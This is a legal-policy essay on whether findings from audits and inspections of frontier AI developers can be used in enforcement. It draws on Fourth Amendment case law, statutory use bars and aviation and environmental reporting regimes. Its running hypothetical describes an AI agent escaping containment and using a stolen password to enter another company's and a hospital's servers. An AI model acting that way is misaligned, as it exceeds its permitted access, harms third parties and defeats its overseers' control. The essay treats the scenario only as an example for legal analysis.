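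The purpose cases also bear much less on fines than on prosecutions, because *Edmond* and *Ferguson* dealt with evidence for criminal cases. Mine inspectors have always looked for violations that carry civil penalties, and nobody in *Dewey* thought this made their visits police searches. An AI developer that wants protection from a $1 million fine would need a statute, because these cases don't provide it.

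### Would a use bar make inspections easier to justify?

Supporters of a use bar can tell legislators that courts may let the government inspect with fewer formalities if it gives up using the findings to punish. *Ferguson* gives this argument some support, because the Court contrasted the hospital's policy with drug tests it had upheld earlier, where officials did not hand results to the police for prosecution. A statute that kept audit findings away from prosecutors would make it almost impossible to claim that inspectors were looking for crimes.

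But purpose is only one thing a court considers. Kansas kennel inspectors referred criminal matters to local police and left public health to another department, yet Vratil still stopped their surprise visits because the state had not shown that it needed them. A use bar would not have shown that need. It might even weaken the government's case for surprise inspections, since a company with nothing to fear from an inspector has less reason to hide evidence. In *Camara* the Court also rejected the idea that people have full protection only when officials suspect them of a crime. A developer has an interest in keeping its weights private even if nobody will ever use them in court.

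*Burger* further weakens the bargain because it shows that the government can sometimes inspect without a warrant and still prosecute based on what it finds. A bar on using the findings would probably help most where the search affects people rather than business records, as with compulsory interviews or users' conversations.

### Private auditors

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The agents could look at what the employees had already found, because the private search had ended the owner's privacy in it. The employees' search did not give the agents permission to open everything else.

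An evaluator such as METR that tests a model by agreement with the developer is in the same position as the employees. If it reports a violation, even if doing so breaches a confidentiality agreement, the Constitution does not stop the state from using the report. The attorney general could read the log entries the evaluator had seen, but would need a subpoena or a warrant for the rest of the file.

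The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company's search if the government requires or encourages it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railroads to test workers' blood and urine after serious accidents, and allowed but did not require other tests. Although the railroads were private companies, the Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the rules removed legal obstacles to testing, made clear that the government wanted it and gave the government access to the results. The Court then upheld the tests. According to Justia, it reasoned that railroad workers expect less privacy because their industry has long been heavily regulated.

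In some ways the Illinois audit involves the state more than the optional railroad tests did, because the state orders the audit, decides what it must cover and receives the report. The state's lawyers could reply that the developer chooses and pays the auditor and redacts the report before the state sees it. These differences matter, but most of them concern how the state conducts the search, not whether it ordered one. The argument for state involvement would be stronger for the FRONTIER Act's verification organizations, which the government would license and whose unredacted reports it could read.

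Even if a court treated the auditor as an agent of the state, the developer might still lose. A yearly audit with a defined subject gives a company far more warning than a hotel gets when a policeman arrives at the desk. The state's case is weakest on precompliance review, because a developer that thinks its auditor has asked for too much would want a ruling before it faces a penalty for an inadequate audit. A chance to sue first would presumably satisfy McMahon. Legislators could avoid the dispute by letting a judge settle disagreements over access and suspending penalties until the judge rules.

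### The people in the logs

Users, like developers, have privacy at stake, because logs contain what they typed and prosecutors already want those logs. In September 2025, federal investigators were looking for a suspect in a child exploitation case. They knew only his online name and that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. They obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who wrote that prompt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

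Under the third-party doctrine, people lose their Fourth Amendment protection for information that they voluntarily give to a company, such as a bank. For decades this let the government argue that it needed no warrant to get such records from the company. The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a phone's location records from a wireless carrier. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of May 2026, no federal court appeared to have ruled on whether chatbot conversations have similar protection.

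*Chatrie* came out the following month. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had made Google identify phones that were near the building at the time. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little for constitutional protection and that users had chosen to turn on the service that recorded it. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments, reasoning that the Constitution applies however little officials read and that people do not give up their privacy by using ordinary features of a phone. The majority compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user reasonably regards as his own even when Google stores them.

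The Court did not mention chatbots in its holding, but a conversation with an AI assistant is much more like an email than a list of cancelled cheques. A court would probably now hold that a government inspector who reads such conversations is searching the users, even if she reads only ten out of millions. The decision's reach is less clear for a company's automated agents, whose logs may contain no personal conversation. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked whether the majority meant to end the third-party doctrine for everything people share through smartphone apps.

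The decision left open whether the warrant was valid. It also did not address whether the evidence was admissible because the police had acted in good faith, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out. According to Justice Jackson's separate opinion, the police first asked for more data on all 19 phones they had found, and cut the list to nine only because Google insisted. An AI developer that wants to please its regulator may not push back on a broad request for audit data.

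Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so a developer generally can't have evidence against it excluded on the ground that inspectors violated its users' privacy. An agency could avoid most of the privacy problem by having the developer remove names and irrelevant conversations before an inspector sees the logs. How well that works with copied data is both a technical and a legal question.

### When an illegal inspection still produces evidence

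If inspectors had no right to enter, a criminal court will usually exclude the evidence they found, a remedy known as the exclusionary rule. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), a case about warrantless inspections of businesses that dealt in used cars and parts, the Supreme Court created an exception for officials who reasonably relied on a statute that a court later struck down. The first developer inspected under a new AI law might therefore persuade a court to strike down the law and still have the evidence used against it at trial.

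Courts exclude illegally obtained evidence less often in civil cases. In *United States v. Janis* (1976), Los Angeles police seized gambling records under a defective warrant that they had believed valid, and federal tax officials used the records to assess unpaid tax. The Supreme Court allowed this because it thought that punishing a federal agency in a civil case would do little to deter city police from making mistakes in criminal cases. That reasoning is weaker if the same federal agency conducts an illegal AI inspection and then seeks a fine.

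In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to exclude evidence from an unlawful arrest in a deportation case, which is a civil proceeding. It reasoned partly that deportation is meant to end a continuing violation, not to punish a past one. The Court suggested that nobody would want a judge to ignore a leaking hazardous waste dump because an official had found the leak illegally. Model weights that contractors can copy are a close equivalent, because the danger continues until the developer secures them.

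The Fifth Circuit turned this idea into a rule for workplace safety in *Smith Steel Casting Co. v. Brock* (1986). The government could use evidence from an unlawful inspection to make an employer correct a hazard, but not to impose penalties for past violations unless the inspectors had acted in good faith. This is the closest that American courts have come to the repair-only rule, though it applies only when the inspection was illegal. The decision binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and not in California, where the best-known AI developers are.

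### The three findings and how the inspector got in

Whether the government can use each of the three findings depends more on how someone obtained it than on what it shows. Suppose a government inspector has an administrative warrant to check whether a developer followed its safety framework. If she finds that nobody ran a promised test, the agency can use that finding to seek a penalty because the warrant covers it. If she then reads logs of the AI agents' activity and sees that an agent entered another company's computers, a prosecutor may use what she saw while doing her job. But if the agency wants to search the logs again to prove a computer crime, *Tyler* suggests that it needs a criminal warrant.

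Whether the investor messages can be used in enforcement depends on where she found them. If executives discussed misleading investors in the same email thread in which they cancelled the test, she read the messages legitimately and can pass them on. If she opened a folder of draft earnings statements out of curiosity, she went beyond the warrant, and a court could exclude the messages from a fraud trial. The Securities and Exchange Commission could still subpoena the originals, although the developer might object if the Commission only knew to ask because of the illegal search. Such cooperation between agencies also raises due-process problems.

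Suppose a statute lets the inspector enter without a warrant. If a court decides that frontier AI is closely regulated and the statute passes the *Burger* test, the results are much the same as with a warrant, except that the statute limits what she may examine. If the statute fails, the developer's best hope is to exclude evidence of the skipped test from a penalty case. Under *Smith Steel*, that would probably fail too if the inspector had relied on the statute in good faith. Either way, the agency could order the developer to run the test and contain its agents.

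A voluntary private audit gives the developer the least constitutional protection. The auditor can report all three findings to anyone, subject to contract, and prosecutors can use them. A developer that volunteers for a safety audit may therefore be worse off than one that waits for an inspector with a warrant, unless it negotiates strict confidentiality or legislators protect voluntary audits. If the law compels the audit, the developer can argue under *Skinner* that the auditor acted for the state. This argument helps little with the skipped test, which a lawful compulsory audit would cover anyway. It could matter for the investor messages if the auditor found them while reading files unrelated to the framework.

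## Whether a statutory bar holds

The Constitution does little to keep lawfully obtained findings from enforcers, so a developer that wants its findings protected needs a statute. Congress has passed such statutes for information including census returns, tax records, hospital reports and road-safety data. Courts usually enforce the protection stated in the text and refuse to extend it. A bar on using audit findings could therefore hold, but its drafters would have to anticipate the ways around it.

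### What agencies may share without a bar

Parallel proceedings are simultaneous civil and criminal investigations of the same conduct. The leading decision on them is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Kordel* (1970). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had started a civil case to seize two of a company's products. In January 1961 the agency sent the company written questions, and within two weeks it gave notice that it was also considering criminal charges. Feldten, a company officer, answered the questions, and prosecutors later convicted him and the company's president, Kordel.

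The Court ruled for the government even though it assumed that the answers had given prosecutors evidence or leads. It reasoned that an agency trying to protect consumers from misbranded drugs should not have to choose between a quick civil case and a later prosecution. It suggested that the result might differ if officials had brought the civil case solely to gather evidence for a prosecution, or had not told the defendant they were considering one.

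Later courts have not required much warning. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began investigating FLIR Systems, an Oregon company that sold infrared cameras. Within weeks federal prosecutors secretly opened their own investigation. The SEC questioned executives in Oregon at the prosecutors' request, so that the Portland office could charge anyone who lied. When an executive's lawyer asked whether the SEC was working with prosecutors, its attorney declined to answer and referred him to a standard form. The trial judge called this trickery and dismissed the criminal charges. In *United States v. Stringer*, Judge Schroeder (2008), writing for the federal appeals court that covers the West Coast, reinstated them because the form had warned every witness that the SEC often shares its files with prosecutors, and no official had lied.

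An Alabama judge had taken a stricter view in the prosecution of Richard Scrushy, the head of HealthSouth. She held that once an SEC investigation and a criminal one have effectively merged, the SEC must tell witnesses about the criminal one. The law firm Willkie (2008) concluded that the *Stringer* ruling had left that reasoning with almost no force.

The Fifth Circuit did find deceit in *United States v. Tweel* (1977), and excluded the records that a taxpayer had handed over. His accountant had asked whether a "special agent" was involved in the audit, because special agents handle criminal cases. The tax official truthfully answered no, but didn't mention that the Justice Department's organised crime section had asked for the audit. An AI regulator can avoid this problem by printing a warning like the SEC's on every request. A developer that reads the warning could refuse a voluntary test,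 but not a compulsory inspection.

A developer also cannot refuse to produce records because they would incriminate it, since the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination belongs only to people. In *Kordel*, the Supreme Court noted that a company must appoint someone who can answer questions on its behalf without incriminating himself. *Braswell v. United States* (1988) was a harder case, because prosecutors sought the records of a one-man corporation from the man himself. The Court held that he had to produce them, but that prosecutors could not tell the jury he had personally done so.

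An engineer can refuse to answer a government inspector's questions if the answers might incriminate her, but her employer can fire her for refusing to answer a private auditor's. In 2019, Judge McMahon, who decided the New York car-service case, found that the government had in effect outsourced an investigation of interest-rate rigging to Deutsche Bank, which questioned a trader who would have lost his job if he refused. She treated his statements as compelled but let the charges stand because prosecutors had not used the statements. An engineer questioned in an Illinois audit might argue that her answers were also compelled, but she would have to show that the state had directed the interview and not just ordered the audit.

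The company may also have reasons to give regulators evidence against its own staff. In the FLIR case, a lawyer who represented both the company and its former finance chief told the SEC about a suspicious $4.6 million accounting entry, apparently to show that the company was cooperating. The appeals court let prosecutors use the evidence, partly because the SEC had warned the lawyer about the conflict of interest.

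### Proving where evidence came from

The strongest American protection against derivative use comes from the law on compelled testimony. Chan Robles' *The Power To Compel Testimony and Disclosure* explains that the government can make a witness testify by granting him immunity, which removes the risk of self-incrimination that justified his silence. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that this immunity is sufficient if it bars prosecutors from using his testimony or anything derived from it. They may still charge him with the crime he described, but they must prove that all their evidence came from sources independent of his testimony.

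That burden is heavy even for careful prosecutors. When Oliver North testified to Congress in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran, prosecutors sealed the evidence they already had and avoided watching him on television. They won convictions, but an appeals court set them aside in 1990 because trial witnesses had watched his testimony. The court required a line-by-line check of whether it had shaped theirs, and the prosecutor eventually dropped the case.

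An investigator who has read a developer's logs would face the same difficulty. Suppose an entry records that an agent used a stolen password to enter a hospital's billing server at 3.14 a.m. on 9 July. The investigator then knows whom to call, which night to ask about and what kind of break-in to look for. If the hospital complained to the police on 10 July, before the audit, prosecutors can use the date of the complaint to prove an independent source. If it complained in September, after the audit, they must show that nobody who had read the log prompted the complaint. Prosecutors could prepare by keeping a dated record of what they knew before the audit and by giving the case to staff who have not seen the findings.

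*Kastigar* protects individuals, so a company that develops AI could claim similar protection only if Congress wrote it into a statute. The drafters would need to specify who has the burden of proof. If they didn't, a court might well put it on the developer, which would then have to prove how investigators obtained their evidence without having seen the investigators' files.

A bar that covers only the report is much weaker. The attorney general could read in the report that an agent had entered the hospital's server, then subpoena the developer's logs for that night and show them to a jury. The bar would still protect the auditor's opinions and whatever engineers had told the auditor, because those appear only in the report.

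If the law bars the use of anything officials learn from the report, a developer can challenge the later work of every official who reads it. Agencies therefore have a reason to keep the report from anyone who might bring a case. A safety official who finds a dangerous flaw in one company's containment might then hesitate to warn a colleague who investigates its competitors. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting only the company that underwent the audit.

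### How courts have treated real bars

Federal law has long promised companies that their census returns will be used only for statistical purposes. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded a paper company's own copies of its returns. The Supreme Court held that the statute protected only the copies at the Census Bureau. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government was breaking its word. Congress agreed with him and in 1962 made companies' own copies immune from subpoenas.

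After the 1980 census, local governments that suspected it had missed residents wanted the Census Bureau's address lists so they could check. They had a legitimate reason to ask, because population affects how much federal money an area receives. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court denied them the lists because Congress had protected the raw data as well as people's names and had made no exception for worthy purposes.

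Congress can also withdraw the protection, because a statute cannot bind a later Congress. In 1942 Congress suspended census confidentiality for the war, and historians later found that the Census Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Those people had answered the 1940 census while the law still promised confidentiality. If an agency has already deleted its audit records, however, it has none to hand over.

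A federal bar can restrict state courts and private plaintiffs too. Congress barred plaintiffs from using data that local governments compile when applying for federal road safety money, to encourage those governments to identify dangerous roads. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a man whose wife had died at an intersection in Washington State sought the county's accident records. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the bar but read it to cover only what the county's road department had gathered for its application. The sheriff's own accident reports were not protected, even if the road department held copies. Under a similar bar on audit findings, an AI developer's original logs would also be unprotected unless the statute expressly covered them.

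An airline can't be sure that a court will protect its safety reports in a damages suit, because the federal aviation rules mainly restrict what the FAA does with safety information. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal judge gave pilots' reports to the airline's safety programme limited protection from the victims' lawyers. A judge in Kentucky refused to do the same after a Comair crash in 2006, partly because Congress had passed laws on such reports without making them privileged.

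Hospitals have a federal privilege for patient safety records, but they have lost some of it when state law also requires the same records. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), a patient's family sought the hospital's reports of medical errors. The hospital had placed them in its patient safety system and claimed the privilege. Florida's Supreme Court ordered disclosure because state law required hospitals to make such reports and gave patients a right to see them. In 2024, a federal appeals court read the privilege more broadly, holding that a hospital need not have prepared a document solely for its patient safety organization to claim it.

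The Florida decision matters for any bar that Congress might add to compulsory AI audits. If a federal statute protected audit material but left state-law obligations unchanged, a court could decide that the protection does not cover the audit report Illinois requires.

An English court instead based its decision on how each record came to exist. After a vintage jet crashed during an air show at Shoreham in August 2015, killing 11 people, Sussex Police asked the High Court for material that accident investigators had collected. In 2016 the judges refused to release the pilot's statements, because investigators could compel people to talk and future witnesses might say less if the police could read their answers. They also withheld the results of the investigators' tests. But they released cockpit film, which was recorded for private purposes and would have existed without any investigation.

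### The dispute over tax data

The dispute over American tax records shows what can happen to a legal limit on how information is used when an administration wants it for another purpose. After Watergate, when the White House had used tax information against its enemies, Congress made returns confidential and listed the exceptions in detail. One exception lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give certain information to officials "personally and directly engaged" in a non-tax criminal investigation, for use only in that investigation.

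For years the IRS manual told staff to reject requests that asked only for an address, but in April 2025 the IRS agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the addresses of people under criminal investigation for staying in the country after a final order to leave. Groups representing immigrants asked a court to stop the agreement. Judge Edwards, writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026), rejected their request in February. Congress had given extra protection to information that taxpayers supply, but it had expressly excluded names and addresses from that protection under the disclosure exception at issue. The old manual did not help the groups because it had never had the force of law.

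The government did much worse when courts examined how it had carried out the agreement. ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS disclosed 47,289 before a judge stopped it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). An agency making such a request must supply the taxpayer's address. However, the IRS accepted any five or nine digits in the address field, as Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* (2026) reports. The IRS later admitted that some entries contained phrases such as "Unknown Address", and said ICE had supplied incomplete addresses for under 5% of the people whose addresses the IRS disclosed. ICE also named the same contact for all 1.28 million requests, according to Mundo Now's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks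 IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026), and one employee could hardly have been personally engaged in that many investigations.

The cases overlapped:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April 2025 | The IRS and the Department of Homeland Security sign the agreement |
| Summer 2025 | The IRS sends ICE 47,289 addresses |
| 21 November 2025 | A Washington judge stops the IRS from sharing more, except in strict compliance with the statute |
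| 5 February 2026 | A Massachusetts judge forbids ICE to use what it already has |
| 24 February 2026 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to block the agreement itself |
| 8 September 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the November order |
| 7 October 2026 | The First Circuit hears the government's appeal in the Massachusetts case |

The government argued that the groups had no standing to sue and that the agreement was not a final decision that courts can review, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*. The September ruling rejected these arguments as applied to the data procedure and found that the procedure probably broke the law. At the October hearing, the judges suggested that the government's reading could let it target almost anyone's returns (Manganis, 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). The First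 Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The limit held in the end, but ICE had the addresses for about half a year before a court forbade it to use them. The September opinion acknowledged that unlawful disclosures would be "difficult or impossible to remedy", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. An AI developer would be able to prove harm from a disclosure more easily than the immigrants' groups could. But it would first have to learn of the disclosure, and the groups knew about this one mainly because journalists reported it.

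The litigation also shows that a purpose limit constrains officials most through its specific requirements. The general promise of confidentiality did not stop the IRS from agreeing to share addresses, but judges stopped the actual transfers because Congress had specified what a request must contain and who may receive the answer. A law that allowed officials to use AI audit findings "for safety purposes" would give a court little to enforce, since an administration could describe many investigations as safety work. A court could much more easily enforce a law that required a written request for each finding from a named official working on a named case.

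The tax statute makes wilful disclosure a crime and lets taxpayers sue for damages, but it has no rule on whether evidence that the IRS disclosed unlawfully can be used. Courts have generally let prosecutors use such evidence, as the Ninth Circuit did in *United States v. Michaelian* (1986), because Congress had chosen other remedies. A developer could therefore prove that an agency had broken a similar bar and still face the evidence at trial. Congress would have to exclude the evidence expressly to prevent this.

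### Who remains outside a bar

How far a bar reaches depends heavily on which legislature passes it:

| Who wants the finding | Would a federal bar stop them? | Would an Illinois bar stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal prosecutors and agencies | Yes, if the text covers them | No |
| State attorneys general | Yes, if the text covers them | Only the one in Illinois |
| Private plaintiffs | Yes, if the text covers lawsuits | Probably, in suits under Illinois law |
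| Congress | Usually not | No |
| Foreign regulators | No | No |

Congress seldom restricts its own committees. The tax statute gives the committees that write tax law a right to see anyone's returns, and in December 2022 one of them published six years of Donald Trump's. A committee that obtained an AI audit report could publish it too. Almost any witness might then have read the report, and a prosecutor bound by a derivative-use bar would face the same problem that defeated the case against North.

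A foreign regulator can also affect an American case. British officials investigating interest-rate rigging compelled two London bankers, Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, to answer questions. They showed the answers to another trader, who later testified against the two men in New York. The Second Circuit reversed the convictions in 2017 because American prosecutors had not proved that the trader's testimony was unaffected by the answers he had read. If the EU's AI Office compelled an engineer to explain an escape and passed on her answers, American prosecutors could lose a case against her. The company would have no such defence. The AI Office could also ignore an American bar and demand the developer's logs itself.

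Whistleblowers are harder to address in a statute. An engineer who watched her team skip a test knew about it before any auditor arrived, and a use bar should not stop her from telling the attorney general. But if the bar covers everything officials derive from an audit, the developer could argue that she understood the test's importance only because of the auditor's questions. Legislators can avoid this argument by exempting whatever employees know first-hand. The exemption would weaken the developer's protection considerably, since much of what an auditor learns in interviews is something at least one employee already knows.

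### Promises in testing agreements

The Commerce Department's testing institute examines models by agreement with their developers. If it promised a developer in writing that nobody would use the results in enforcement, the promise might bind the institute, depending on its wording and who signed it. It probably would not bind the Justice Department or the FTC, because the Commerce Department has no power to decide whom federal prosecutors charge or which companies the FTC sues.

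The Supreme Court has long held that anyone who deals with the government must check what its officials have authority to promise. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a local representative of a federal insurer told farmers that the insurer would cover their wheat. The regulations did not allow this, so the farmers got nothing when the crop failed.

Even prosecutors' promises can be narrower than they look. In 2007, federal prosecutors in Florida agreed that the United States would not charge Jeffrey Epstein's possible accomplices. The Second Circuit held in 2024 that this agreement did not bind the federal prosecutors in New York who had convicted Ghislaine Maxwell. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, however, threw out Bill Cosby's conviction in 2021 because he had given up a constitutional right in reliance on a prosecutor's decision. A district attorney had announced that he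 would not charge Cosby, who then testified in a civil suit without claiming his privilege against self-incrimination. A later district attorney used that testimony to convict him. A developer that hands over its weights has no such privilege to give up, and the testing institute that receives them is not a prosecutor.

Agreements between agencies offer a developer even less protection. Edwards described the agreement between the IRS and Homeland Security as a policy statement without legal effect. Government lawyers had told his court that the IRS would not answer a request unless ICE supplied the taxpayer's name and address, but two weeks before the ruling they admitted that the IRS had already answered ICE without receiving both. If the testing institute and the FTC signed a similar document about test results, a developer probably couldn't enforce it.

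The developer would be safer if the Justice Department and the FTC signed the testing agreement themselves. The agreement should name the violations it covers and bind every prosecutor's office. State attorneys general would still be free to act, which is one reason a developer might prefer a statute. If officials lied about where the test results would go, the developer could also ask a court to exclude the results under *Tweel*. It would have no basis for that request if the officials made no promises and told no lies.

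### The intrusion and the investor messages

In the earlier example, an auditor finds that an agent broke into another company's computers and that executives may have misled investors. Without a statutory bar, the attorney general can pass both findings to federal prosecutors and the SEC, and all of them can investigate at once. The developer has to produce its logs and emails, but its engineers and executives can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them.

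A statute that barred only the report would barely slow an investigation of the intrusion, since prosecutors could still subpoena the original logs. But they would lose the engineers' explanation of how the agent got out, which may be the only evidence of whether anyone was careless. An English court would probably make a similar distinction, because the logs resemble the cockpit film and the explanation resembles the pilot's statements.

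If the bar also covers leads from the audit, prosecutors need evidence from a source independent of it. A victim's complaint would be enough if it came before the auditor's finding. But the victim might learn of the intrusion only from a legally required notice, which the developer could send only because the auditor had found the intrusion. A court could reasonably treat a complaint made after that notice as derived from the audit, and the duty to notify would then protect the developer from prosecution. Congress should provide that anything a victim finds in its own records after such a notice counts as independent evidence.

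If the statute bars only the use of the report itself, the SEC can subpoena the investor messages even if it learned of them from the auditor. If the bar also covers leads, the SEC needs another reason to request the messages, such as a shareholder's complaint or its own review of a stock offering. It would often have one if the developer had recently gone public, but it would have to document that reason before anyone at the agency read the audit report.

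## Whether protection makes companies more candid

A bar on using audit findings in enforcement deprives the state of evidence, so it is worth having only if people disclose more under it than they otherwise would. Supporters of a bar assume they do, while supporters of full use doubt it or think the gain is too small. Nobody has tested the claim on AI audits, and the available evidence comes from pilots, factories and hospitals.

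### Near misses with and without immunity

In January 1968 the FAA began a study of near mid-air collisions. It promised not to punish people who reported one, and an FAA circular extended the promise to pilots, controllers and anyone else involved. The promise ended on 31 December 1971, according to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972). Reports averaged 1,620 a year while it lasted and fell to 231 in 1972, according to McKenzie and Shughart's *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*. Near collisions can't have fallen by 86% that quickly, so most of the drop must have been in reporting.

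The FAA also cancelled its reporting form on the day immunity ended, which made reports harder to file. The way it counted reports may have changed too. Moore (1987) explains in *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress, that before 1985 the FAA's database included only near misses that its inspectors had investigated, and that some reports were never investigated. If the earlier total included every report, the comparison exaggerates the drop. Even so, this is the clearest case of reports falling after protection ended.

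### Moving the reports to NASA

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, but only pilots at their own airline heard about it, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The FAA responded in 1975 with a programme that waived penalties for people who reported hazards, but few people reported any. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes the low number of reports to an earlier study of near misses, because pilots' groups believed that the FAA had manipulated its data or left some out.

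NASA took over the programme in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold, according to the head of the controllers' union, who was arguing to keep immunity at the time. Charles Billings, who worked on the system at NASA, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months. Since the FAA had already offered to waive penalties, the increase probably had more to do with who received the reports than with immunity. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA had also persuaded the main aviation organisations to recommend the new system to their members, which must have helped.

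In 1979 the FAA proposed to end the waiver, and the president of the airline pilots' union warned that nobody would then report in detail. The two sides compromised, so that a report no longer protected everyone involved in an incident, only the person who filed it. Reports still kept rising, to about 32,000 a year according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). But Eisenbraun expected the change to produce more reports about each incident, because everyone who wanted protection now had to file separately, so the increase may not show that people will report under fairly modest protection.

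The dispute also produced an estimate of how many enforcement cases are lost to immunity. The FAA said that in 1976 and 1977 it completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and lost another 116 to the waiver, about a quarter of the combined total. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the agency, replied that 28% of the lost cases had failed only because the FAA did not ask NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed. Immunity itself therefore probably blocked fewer cases than the FAA claimed, but not a trivial number.

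### Why more reports don't prove fewer accidents

| Period | Who received the reports | Who escaped a penalty | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–71 | FAA | People who reported | 1,620 a year (near misses only) |
| 1972 | FAA | Nobody | 231 (near misses only) |
| 1976–79 | NASA | Everyone involved in a reported incident | Over 5,000 a year (all hazards) |
| 2019 | NASA | The person who filed | 107,879 |
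| 2020 | NASA | The person who filed | 65,656 |
| 2023 | NASA | The person who filed | 106,087 |

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives the recent totals. By April 2026 the system was generally receiving more than 10,000 reports a month. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, presumably because the pandemic had grounded so many flights. The waiver stayed the same, so it did not cause the fall.

Other things affect the number of reports too. In 1979 the head of the FAA complained that an airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. A pilot who does that is seeking protection from a possible penalty, and the report may contain nothing useful. The mix of reporters has also changed. Controllers filed 44.5% of the early reports that Eisenbraun describes but only 3% of those that NASA received in February 2026, so the totals don't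 measure the candour of any one group.

Record-keeping can matter as much as candour. After dismissing most of its controllers in 1981 for striking, the FAA cited a falling number of near misses as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found many that were missing from the database. When the FAA corrected its figures, the number of near misses for 1984 rose from 299 to 589, as Moore recounts.

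Near-miss reports also do not predict collisions. The FAA told Congress that it had found no statistical correlation between the two. In 1985 it logged 777 near misses, but there were only 24 collisions, the second-lowest total in 20 years. A pilot can report any encounter that felt too close, whatever the distance, so a nervous pilot may describe the same event differently from another pilot.

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* treats a decline as an encouraging sign that operators have made flying safer, but the foundation also plans to check whether people have grown tired of reporting.

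The content of reports is better evidence of candour. About 70% of the early reports to NASA described human error, and a NASA official testified that people admitted mistakes in them that they would not tell anyone else. An AI auditor would want engineers to be this candid. But nobody collected comparable reports from people without protection, so it isn't clear how much the waiver contributed.

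Some reports clearly prevented danger. Near Las Vegas, a controller told a pilot flying at night to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked for the minimum safe altitude at least three times before learning that it was 4,800 feet. His report was the second about the same problem, and the FAA changed its procedures after NASA passed on the warning. The rules made the pilot responsible for avoiding the mountains, so without the waiver he might have kept quiet. NASA calls the number of accidents such reports have prevented "unknowable".

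### Companies that report their own pollution

Factories are a closer parallel to AI developers than pilots are, because pilots report to protect their own licences, while managers and lawyers decide what a company discloses. Most of the research concerns the EPA's policy of reducing penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations.

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. Both sides of the AI debate can therefore cite the study. Immunity seems to have encouraged disclosure, but so did the fear of being caught, and a bar on using audit findings in enforcement might discourage disclosure if it removed that fear. The study doesn't show how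 much each mattered, because states that grant immunity may differ in other ways from states that don't.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (2006), by contrast, found that inspections and enforcement didn't appear to make companies more likely to use the policy. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that regulators had caught breaking environmental law in the same period. Regulators often catch violators by inspecting them, so the comparison group had probably faced more inspections than the average company. That would make any effect of inspections on disclosure hard to see.

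The same study found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that companies tended to disclose reporting violations, such as a missing form, rather than more serious breaches of emission limits or permits. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) suggest a reason in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. A company that investigates itself may increase the chance that a regulator learns of the problem, for example through a disgruntled employee, and the discount may be too small to justify that risk when the violation is serious. An AI developer offered a similar discount might admit to publishing a document late but not disclose that a model is dangerous.

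Disclosure is useful only if companies then behave better. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) studied facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Those that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but the study found no evidence of either among facilities with poor records. The later version of the paper (Toffel and Short 2011) again found that companies that reported their own violations improved. However, these companies may already have decided to clean up before reporting, so the policy may not have caused the improvement.

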